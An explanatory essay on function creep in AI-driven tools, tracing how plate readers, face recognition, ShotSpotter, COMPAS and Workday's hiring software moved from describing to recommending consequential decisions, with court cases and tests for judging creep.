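# Function creep in AI: from tools that describe to tools that recommend decisions

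## What is function creep, and how does describing differ from recommending?

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose, in a way the people affected could reasonably contest. Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of an employer that installs a system to control access to its grounds and later uses it to track attendance or check whether workers wear face masks. Writers on surveillance, data protection and technology law often use the term, usually as a criticism.

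One form of function creep in AI is the shift from describing to recommending. A perception tool is software whose output is a description, such as a detection, label, match, transcript or estimate. A decision recommender is software whose output ranks, proposes or triggers an action, or whose users treat it as if it did. The difference matters most when the decision is consequential, meaning it materially affects a person's liberty, work, money, health or life. Software that reads license plates is a perception tool. Once police stop drivers because software has flagged their routes, they are using a decision recommender, however it is marketed.

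### An imperceptible change, and a contestable one

The term "function creep" was popular but had no worked-out definition until the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops supplied one in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

"Proper" refers to what a system is supposed to do, and people can disagree about that. "Transformative" separates creep from mere growth. A police database that doubles in size has grown, but it may have crept if officers begin to search it for a new kind of suspect. "Therewith" links the two halves of the definition. The change comes in steps that each look like a little more of the same, so nobody treats their sum as a new thing or has the argument that a new thing would have provoked. In Koops's terms, a change that looks linear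 is really non-linear. An earlier abstract of the paper, on The Living Library's page *The Concept of Function Creep*, separates creep from innovation on the same point, saying that creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because too few people have acknowledged it as a change that needs discussion.

Swedish surveillance law shows how function creep can happen in full public view. Markus Naarttijärvi traces the history in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In the early 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping, under a court order, of foreigners it believed belonged to terrorist organizations but could not deport because they would be in danger abroad. This usually affected no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, a committee considered widening the exception and called it out of the question.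 A 2007 law widened preventive surveillance anyway, and the government cited the old law as a precedent. From 2012, agencies could collect records of past communications, including the location of phones, without meeting any set level of suspicion. The drafters of each law compared it only with the one before, so people lost sight of how far surveillance had expanded since the 1970s.

Two other kinds of change are distinct from function creep. Naarttijärvi describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays the same while the protections around it weaken. In 2015, for example, Sweden replaced a requirement of "particular reasons to assume" that someone would commit a serious crime with a test of "significant risk". *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) distinguishes function creep from a change of direction within an unchanged purpose, as when a welfare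 system that both supports and controls claimants begins to emphasize one over the other. Either change can harm people as badly as function creep does, but an investigator who looks only for new uses will miss both.

Kornweitz thinks the whole framing is mistaken because face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed". On this view, taking on new functions is their "modus operandi" rather than an exception, and calling a new use creep implies that somebody had control over the system and briefly lost it. Kornweitz adds that the original purpose was itself chosen by whoever had the power to define it. Kornweitz also thinks creep can be useful, as when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a hospital risk score by race, a use its makers had not built in. They found that the score rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending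 as a stand-in for need.

Much of this is accurate as a description. People can use plate records to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the cameras went up, and a large language model has no single stated use to depart from. But if repurposing is normal, that is a reason to check for it, just as programmers test because they expect bugs. Kornweitz's main case also stretches the term. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The danger was real, but the World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data, and Kornweitz grants that no algorithm had changed. If a merely possible use counts as function creep, nearly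 every system qualifies from the day it is bought, and the term is no longer useful for telling cases apart.

The point about who defines the purpose still holds. Anyone alleging function creep should therefore look for the original purpose in a dated document, because people tend to recall later what a system was for in ways that suit them.

### From detecting a car to stopping it

Roadside cameras that read license plates are a good running example because the same hardware can support every step from describing to acting. Flock Safety, a large American supplier, told New Mexico legislators in 2025 that its technology identifies a vehicle's plate, make, body type, color and roof racks. The table extends this description, step by step, to action.

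| What the software does | Example | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | A vehicle passed this point at 2:05 p.m. | Whether anything about it matters |
| Labels | Blue pickup, roof rack, this plate number | Whether this vehicle matters |
| Marks as unusual | The route differs from the normal pattern | Whether unusual means suspicious |
| Ranks for attention | First of forty vehicles to look at | Whether to act on any of them |
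| Proposes an action | Stop this vehicle | Whether to agree |
| Triggers the action | An order goes straight to a patrol car | Nothing, until after the event |

A photograph's label can usually be checked by looking at the photograph, but whether a route is "unusual" depends on a comparison somebody chose. In an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the US Border Patrol had set its own criteria. People have come under suspicion for taking back roads, renting a car or making a brief visit to the border region. Officials call travel patterns both "abnormal" and "suspicious", though the first word is a statistical remark and the second is close to an accusation.

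According to ASIS International, a hot list is a list police keep of plates that might be connected to crimes, and Flock's system notifies authorized users when a camera detects one. The software finds the match, but the suspicion came earlier, from whoever put the plate on the list. This is the familiar use of the technology, and Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, cites Flock's figure that over 40 percent of surveyed customers credited its technology with a part in at least half of their stolen-vehicle recoveries. Software that flags a route as odd can do so without any earlier suspicion. Jay Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), calls this a leap from investigating suspicion to generating it.

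Where an output falls on the scale from description to trigger depends on the user as well as the software. The Border Patrol's algorithm flags an unusual "pattern of life" for human inspection, and the same flag could be used in different ways. An analyst who studies the flagged routes to learn where smugglers drive is reading a description. An agent who passes a flag to a sheriff's deputy has turned it into a proposal, and if the deputy stops whatever car the agent names, the flag comes close to being a trigger. Deputies can easily find grounds for such a stop. Joel Babb, a Texas deputy who stopped a driver named Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request, testified that under the state traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

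Police can treat even a gap in camera coverage as evidence against a driver. Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped on a road trip in September 2025, told Stanley that the officer thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because the system showed no hits there. The story rests on Knowles's word, and the ACLU campaigns on surveillance, but the stop resembles those that Tau and Burke documented from court and police records.

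### Three routes from one to the other

Sometimes the output stays the same and people change what they do with it. The officer who stopped Knowles tested an alibi with the same kind of plate reads that help find stolen cars. The use of the Border Patrol's hidden cameras changed more slowly. In a 2017 policy document, the Department of Homeland Security said that covert readers would stay up for a set period during an investigation and then come down. Tau and Burke found that in some places readers had become permanent. When an AP photographer visited sites from more than two dozen Arizona permit applications in October 2025, most of the hidden equipment was still there. Software release notes would not record a change like this, because the software need not change. Flock maintains, according to ASIS International, that customers keep full control of how they use their data, which leaves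 the police responsible for this kind of function creep.

A vendor can also build the recommendation into the product. In February 2025 Flock announced a feature named Multi-State Insights, which Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* describes as alerting police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". The word "suspect" can be read two ways here. If police already suspect the vehicle, the alert helps an existing inquiry. If crossing state lines is what makes the vehicle suspect, the software has started to pick out people for police attention. The ACLU also quotes the company urging departments to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states", which fits the second reading better. Unlike a quiet change of use, this one was announced publicly, but the vendor announced it, and a town that bought the cameras to find stolen cars may never have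 discussed it.

The remaining way is to connect the tool to another system, which then acts on its output. Local agencies bought plate readers with federal grants, and the Border Patrol links those readers to its own network, so a county's camera also feeds a federal search for unusual routes. Through Flock alone, the Border Patrol for a time had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states. Flock told the AP that it had paused the pilot program "for now".

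Connections between steps are harder to see when software performs every step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) works through an invented insurance case. Company policy requires escalation of any application with three or more material exceptions, such as an expired certificate. The component that reads the documents finds four. A second component corrects an address, which removes one exception. A third matches a loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate. A fourth judges a discrepancy in floor area too small to matter. The router, which applies the policy, counts one exception and does not escalate. The components that changed the data had no authority over who reviews a case, but together their changes determined the outcome. Kurady and colleagues are mostly affiliated with a vendor, RunCtrl. Because their example is invented,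 it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Judging whether a case is creep

Movement along the scale is not enough to make a case of function creep. Three tests help to decide:

- There is a documented original purpose.
- There is a documented later use with consequences for people.
- Nobody carried out a fresh evaluation between the two.

These tests turn Koops's definition into something an outsider can check. They use a dated document as a proxy for the "proper activity" and a missing evaluation as a proxy for missing debate. The tests find only changes that nobody examined, so they can miss a new use that passed a careful technical evaluation but that people still have good reason to reject.

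Suppose a city buys license plate readers to find stolen cars and later wants to use them to find missing people too. It announces the plan, measures how often the cameras misread plates in the new setting, and publishes the results before the first alert goes out. The purpose has expanded, but this is not function creep in the troubling sense, because the city acknowledged the change and tested for it. Part of the dispute over Project Maven, the US military's image-analysis program, is whether a later use was planned all along. Legal definitions of intended purpose also may not match what a developer tested.

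Real cases are less clear-cut. For the Border Patrol, the 2017 document sets a limit on hidden cameras, and court files record the later stops and searches. But a former official dates the agency's work on pattern recognition to about a decade ago, which may be earlier than that document, and a 2024 budget request to Congress openly said that the system helps to identify travel patterns "indicative of illegal border related activities". Flagging odd routes may therefore have been a purpose almost from the start. The creep is clearer in how long the cameras stay up.

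There is almost no public information on whether the agency has evaluated its plate readers. The agency says that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs them, but the AP could not determine how precisely the algorithm defines an odd route. One former agent claimed an 85 percent success rate in finding contraband, while a former official from another sector knew of no successful interdiction based solely on plate patterns. These are conflicting recollections, not test results. An agency this secretive might have an evaluation it has never published, so the absence of one is usually the hardest part of a function creep allegation to prove.

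A proper evaluation would have to measure at least three quantities. A false positive is a case that the tool flags wrongly. Deputies held Schott by the roadside for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. If software flagged that trip, the flag was a false positive.

The base rate is the share of cases in which what a tool is looking for is present. Greenwood reports the ACLU's claim that less than 1 percent of the vehicles plate readers scan have any link to wrongdoing. With a base rate that low, even a tool that seldom errs can flag more innocent drivers than guilty ones.

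The decision threshold is the score above which a person or other software acts. Lowering it helps police catch more smugglers but also makes them stop more vacationers. A threshold that suits a list for an analyst to review may be far too low for a list of cars to pull over.

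## How did police and court tools meant to inform come to drive arrests and sentences?

Police policies on face recognition usually describe its results as investigative leads that somebody still has to check. But officers at many American departments have arrested people when nothing else connected them to the crime. A gunshot detector, plate readers and a risk score have moved in the same direction. Prison and probation staff used the risk score for planning before judges began to read it at sentencing. The written evidence of function creep is much better for some of these cases than for others.

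### How a face search works

A face recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face, sometimes resizes or sharpens it, and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that encodes its features. It then compares this template with those of the photographs in a gallery, which may hold mugshots, driver's license photos or both. It gives each photograph a similarity score and returns a ranked list of the highest-scoring ones. A detective or analyst looks through the list and decides whether one of the faces is the suspect.

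Some face in the gallery will always be the closest match to the probe image, even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. An agency can set a minimum score so that a search with no close match returns no candidates. But a high minimum would also exclude the right person when the probe image is blurry, so investigators often prefer a low minimum or none. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, states that if the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.

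A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks just like the culprit. Florida's shared system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could search it. Suppose a visitor from Ohio, who has never had a Florida license or arrest, robs a shop in Tampa. A search of FACES may well return the Floridians who look most like the visitor. Their scores may be high, but a score measures how similar two templates are, on a scale that differs between systems. A score of 93 percent does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that two pictures show the same person.

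Police often follow a facial recognition search by putting the candidate it returned in a photo lineup. The software picked the candidate for resembling the culprit, while police pick the other faces, the fillers, for resembling the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, says in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way. If the witness picks the candidate, the police file then contains two identifications, but the second is not independent of the first.

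### The Florence ruling

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter account of the lawsuit that followed, reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer settled on Osorio, and police arrested him that year. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when the man presented the check.

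Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and on November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes the central holding that constitutional protections forbid arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by ...". Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

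Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith declined to grant it on a motion to dismiss. At that early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer did no other checking, and he denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's decision.

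According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's police department already had a policy that treated face recognition as a source of leads and did not let it establish identity on its own. But a department can rewrite its policy or fail to enforce it. If Meredith's reasoning stands, officers who arrest someone on a match alone will risk personal liability, even if department policy allows such arrests.

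### From a candidate list to a "93% match"

According to Dillon's lawsuit, police treated a lead as more certain as it passed from one officer to the next. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the suspect from a screen playing the restaurant's security footage, and Dillon's lawyers believe those photographs became the probe images. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, James Walters, ran the search. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that it had revealed a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

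By then the other candidates were no longer mentioned. The lawyers allege that Walters never told O'Connell how many there were or how they scored. The warrant application described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", whom a witness had also picked from a lineup. The witness, the restaurant's manager, said she was "100%" sure, though she had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl.

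O'Connell had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which is hard to reconcile with a 300-mile drive. Dillon had denied everything by phone and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell had also asked for plate-reader records, and no camera in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles over three days. According to the complaint, O'Connell left all of this evidence out of the warrant application, even though a lack of camera hits had counted against Grace Knowles on her road trip.

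Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later, Gizmodo reports. The arrest and the dropped charges are established, but the claims about what O'Connell knew and deliberately left out are still allegations. Both the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to discuss the case with ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

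The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause solely because a photo appeared in the results. The office has its own interest in the dispute, since the original suit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, though the amended version does not. Still, the office and the man suing over the system's use agree about what its results were supposed to mean.

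The Jacksonville Beach policy, which took effect in April 2022, also calls results "strictly investigative leads". Dillon's lawyers object that it names no step an officer must take to confirm a lead, sets no standard for the probe image and requires no supervisor to review a warrant application. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet limits police to algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank. Even with the percentage filled in, that rule would not test how detectives use the algorithm.

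Three more cases involve other agencies or other kinds of system:

- **Fargo, North Dakota.** Angela Lipps lives in Tennessee, where authorities arrested her in July 2025 at the request of Fargo police. The ACLU lists this among wrongful arrests that followed a false face recognition result. Fargo now faces a lawsuit, and whether the city is liable remains open.
- **Reno, Nevada.** Jason Killinger alleges that an officer arrested him in 2023 because a casino's own system had matched him to a man the casino had banned. The police therefore relied on a search they had not run. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, treats officer training as the central issue.
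- **Jacksonville again.** The sheriff's office that ran Dillon's search also had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina over a car theft and held him for nearly three months, according to Dillon's lawyers. Prosecutors dropped those charges in May 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on another innocent man whom the same office arrested.

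### How often officers skip the checking

The best count comes from The Washington Post, which identified 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases that led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers tried to corroborate a match. Records from the other 23 showed that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence tying them to the crime. In most of these cases officers broke their own department's rules, and one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

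The Post's investigation covered the Florence police department, whose officers had made four such arrests. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor, defended the arrests, saying officers must be free "to use common sense and available methods". One of the four people pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published its findings in January 2025, almost two years before Meredith's ruling.

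The Post counted arrests made without corroboration, and as that guilty plea shows, some of the people arrested were guilty. The 23 departments are ones that kept detailed records and released them, and they may be more or less careful than others, so 15 out of 23 is not a national rate. Still, 15 departments are too many for one or two reckless detectives to account for the problem.

Known wrongful arrests are much rarer. The Washington Post knew of eight in January 2025, and by July 2026 Dillon's lawyers counted 15. Much of that increase reflects late discovery. Maryland police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. According to the ACLU, the police had concealed their use of face recognition from the court. The Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition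 despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that police often did not disclose their use of the software. People who never learn that software identified them cannot challenge the search, so 15 is a minimum.

One of the Post's cases is unusual because the software identified the man correctly. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 check. He was the man in the bank's video, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 check that day, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. The software identified who was in the video, but the police treated its output as identifying who had committed the fraud.

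### The case for face recognition, and whether this is creep

Police have had successes with face recognition. They credit it with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The investigation of that attack produced more than 1,200 convictions. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in a 2019 New York Times essay that the city's detectives requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. When detectives have a blurry video and no witness, they may have no other way to start identifying a suspect.

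These examples mostly support using the tool as the policies describe. In the Capitol investigation, federal agents also collected phone location data and social media posts. O'Neill's figures show that searches produce arrests, but not how many of the people arrested were guilty.

Face recognition easily meets the first two tests for function creep. Dated policies describe its results as leads, and police and court records show arrests based on them. It probably meets the third test too. Its near-perfect laboratory results come from clear photographs, and Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing one face from a list.

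Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* attributes the Post's findings to police practice, which would make them ordinary misconduct. That seems right for a single officer who ignores a rule, but when 15 of 23 departments make arrests of this kind, the unwritten practice has become the tool's real function. A better objection is that police always wanted face searches to end in arrests. They did, but the function still crept, because police came to think less investigation was needed between the search and the arrest.

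### ShotSpotter: from a sound to a suspicious neighborhood

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 meters closer to the first. Software can use these timing differences across several microphones to estimate the location. The company's reviewers listen to the recording and, if it sounds like gunfire, alert the police. The alert reports probable gunfire at a place and time but does not identify who was responsible.

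In August 2021, Chicago's Office of Inspector General published a review of 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or about 9 percent. They documented at least one investigatory stop under the same event number for 1,056, or about 2 percent. The yield was disappointing, but sending patrol cars to alerts was not function creep, because that was the use the city was paying for.

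The office also found that some officers had cited the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone, or for patting someone down during a stop. A record of sounds had become a reason to suspect people who happened to be nearby. The record was also uneven, because Chicago had installed the sensors in only 12 of its 22 police districts. This finding comes from officers' written accounts of stops, which do not establish how common the practice was.

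The company replied that the report had not challenged its accuracy, which it put at 97 percent, and that police can fail to find evidence of real gunfire. The second point is fair, since shooters leave and revolvers do not eject casings. The 97 percent figure is less persuasive because it relied on customers to report errors, and an officer who finds nothing at the scene often cannot tell whether the alert was wrong. Neither argument addresses the use of old alerts as grounds for suspecting people who are in the area later, because even a perfect record of past gunshots would not show whether someone walking down the same street a week later is armed.

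Courts have been cautious even about fresh alerts. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert in Peoria, Illinois, but relied on other circumstances too, including emergency calls.

Chicago shut down ShotSpotter in September 2024. Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised to end the contract, though a majority of the city council wanted to keep the sensors. Supporters argued that alerts bring help to gunshot victims when nobody calls 911. That is a good argument for sending officers and ambulances, but it doesn't justify pat-downs. The pat-downs are a case of function creep, though possibly a small one. On the three tests, the original purpose is clear, a limited number of accounts document the later use, and the inspector general's review cited no test of whether past alerts predict that a given person is carrying a gun.

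### Flock Safety: from a listed plate to an odd route

Flock began by selling license plate readers to neighborhoods worried about theft. Newer features such as Multi-State Insights may also flag vehicles nobody yet suspects, though Flock says its customers decide how to use the data.

American courts have not settled how freely police may search this data. Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) describes courts approving warrantless Flock searches, but Koebler's *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* (2026) covers an October ruling against a search. That search began when someone saw a particular driver go by, and the explanation on the footage was "I just started running her info on Flock". When an automated alert flags an odd route, the software chooses the driver, and a ruling on one kind of search does not automatically cover the other.

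Flock's pause of its Border Patrol pilot did not end the wider practice either. Cushing's *probable cause* cites a September 2026 finding by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data, then send the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Plate readers are one of several sources of these tips, so an agency that loses access to one company's cameras can still produce them.

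Flock is a mixed case on the three tests. Its older product has a clear purpose, and drivers have described police stops prompted by their travel patterns. But the company announced the new feature, so responsibility for any function creep lies with towns that adopted it without a vote or an error rate for the alerts. Proving function creep would require the council's original approval and the police department's current settings, and the answer could differ by town.

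### COMPAS: from planning treatment to passing sentence

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based assessment that Northpointe, now Equivant, developed for prison and probation agencies. It scores people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending and also rates needs such as drug treatment or housing. Both are relevant to deciding how closely to supervise someone and which programs to offer, but a judge's sentence is also supposed to reflect what the person did.

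In Wisconsin, judges received COMPAS risk scores in presentence reports. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and defense had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high risk scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who had helped to create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that in the first place without COMPAS. Decision-makers rarely quantify a tool's influence, but this judge's estimate implies that COMPAS added six months to the original sentence.

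The Wisconsin Supreme Court took up the issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, along with a caution that such scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence. The trial judge mentioned the high risk when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge how it weighed his answers.

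Loomis lost, but the court set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. They must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. They may still consider the score when deciding, for example, whether to divert a low-risk person from prison or what conditions to attach to probation. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must now warn judges that the method is secret, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

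There is a reasonable case for letting judges see the score. They have always guessed whether a defendant will reoffend, and a statistical estimate may be better than a hunch. It can also keep people from being imprisoned unnecessarily. Brennan told ProPublica that he had gradually become less opposed to its use in court because so many decisions are made there.

COMPAS nevertheless passes all three tests, and unusually, most of the evidence comes from the court's own opinion. The court recorded the tool's original purpose and its later use, and noted that nobody had completed a study checking it against Wisconsin's own population. Such a study would have tested only the tool's predictions, not whether a person's predicted conduct should lengthen their punishment. Since 2016 this use has at least been acknowledged and debated, so its continuation in Wisconsin is better described as a disputed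 practice than as creep.

The limits are hard to enforce because they govern a judge's reasoning. An unsigned 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review argued that written warnings were unlikely to make judges much more skeptical of the scores. Loomis's judge said afterward that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Zilly's judge, when asked to reconsider the sentence, had said he would probably have given six months less without the score.

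## How did hiring software move from reading applications to ranking applicants?

Employers first bought applicant tracking systems to collect and store applications. Vendors later added features that infer applicants' skills, compare applicants with the job and sort them. A recruiter with several hundred applications may never open most of them, so the order can determine who gets considered. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, has denied in court that such features amount to recommending anyone.

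### From a résumé to a cutoff

Hiring software first uses a parser to turn a PDF résumé into plain text and sort it into fields such as job titles, dates and degrees. The parser can make mistakes, such as reading straight across a two-column page, but anyone with the original résumé can spot them. The software then infers skills by matching an applicant's phrases to a standard list, so "ran the monthly payroll" may become "payroll administration".

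Next, the software computes how similar the résumé is to the job description. A common method represents each text as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. In the simplest version, where each number records only whether a skill is present, the score is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the number of skills in each text. If a posting lists four skills and a résumé lists three, two of which match, the score is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. If the software also infers from "designed customer surveys" that the applicant knows statistics, which the posting asks for, the score rises to 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.6, the applicant passes only if the software makes that inference.

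Up to this point, the output describes two texts. It becomes a recommendation when recruiters use it to choose whose application to read. If 500 people apply and the recruiter only has time to read the 50 with the highest scores, the cutoff is the fiftieth-highest score. Nobody chose that number, and it will probably rise if more people apply. Employers can also set an explicit cutoff and have the software hide or reject applications that score below it. Many also ask "knockout" questions, such as whether an applicant has a nursing license, and the software can automatically reject people based on their answers without using any AI.

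Workday's Candidate Skills Match performs several of these steps. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), it extracts skills from the posting and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn the feature off, and they decide how to use the labels. But the boundary between "fair" and "low" is also a cutoff, and the vendor normally sets it when the labels are ready-made.

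### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages since 2017 and gotten none of them. One was a Hewlett Packard job that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Mobley claims that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His surviving federal claims rely on disparate impact, the theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

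Workday replied to Mobley's lawsuit that it is a software vendor, not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", and Lin reasoned that Workday could be one if employers had handed it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet's maker is not an agent when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, because the software takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does take part in hiring decisions.

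Lin also raised a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the screening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable in that case. She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself discriminated intentionally. She also rejected the argument, supported by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, that Workday is an employment agency, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

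Like the judge in the Florence case, Lin took the allegations as true, but Mobley's allegations would be weak evidence at a trial. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but a knockout question could produce it. A long run of rejections is also less unusual than it sounds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 3,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time, so some people who apply that often would get no offers even without discrimination.

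In 2025, Mobley asked to notify other applicants over 40 about the age claim, which led to an argument over what counts as recommending. Workday said it does not offer "employment recommendations", so the proposed group had no members. Lin pointed to the company's description of Candidate Skills Match and to its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (although that phrase might mean recommending jobs to workers). On May 16, 2025, she preliminarily certified a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations".

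Lin defined that phrase by two conditions. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application with a result other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. A "low" label that reaches the employer could therefore be enough. Lin left open whether "good" or "fair" would also count. The definition works for deciding whom to notify, but it includes people whose labels the recruiter ignored, so the plaintiffs still have to show that the labels made a difference. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this kind of certification as low.

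Workday has since lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. HR Dive reported that in July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired after Mobley sued. In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, though two federal appeals courts have ruled otherwise (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed for jobs and applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

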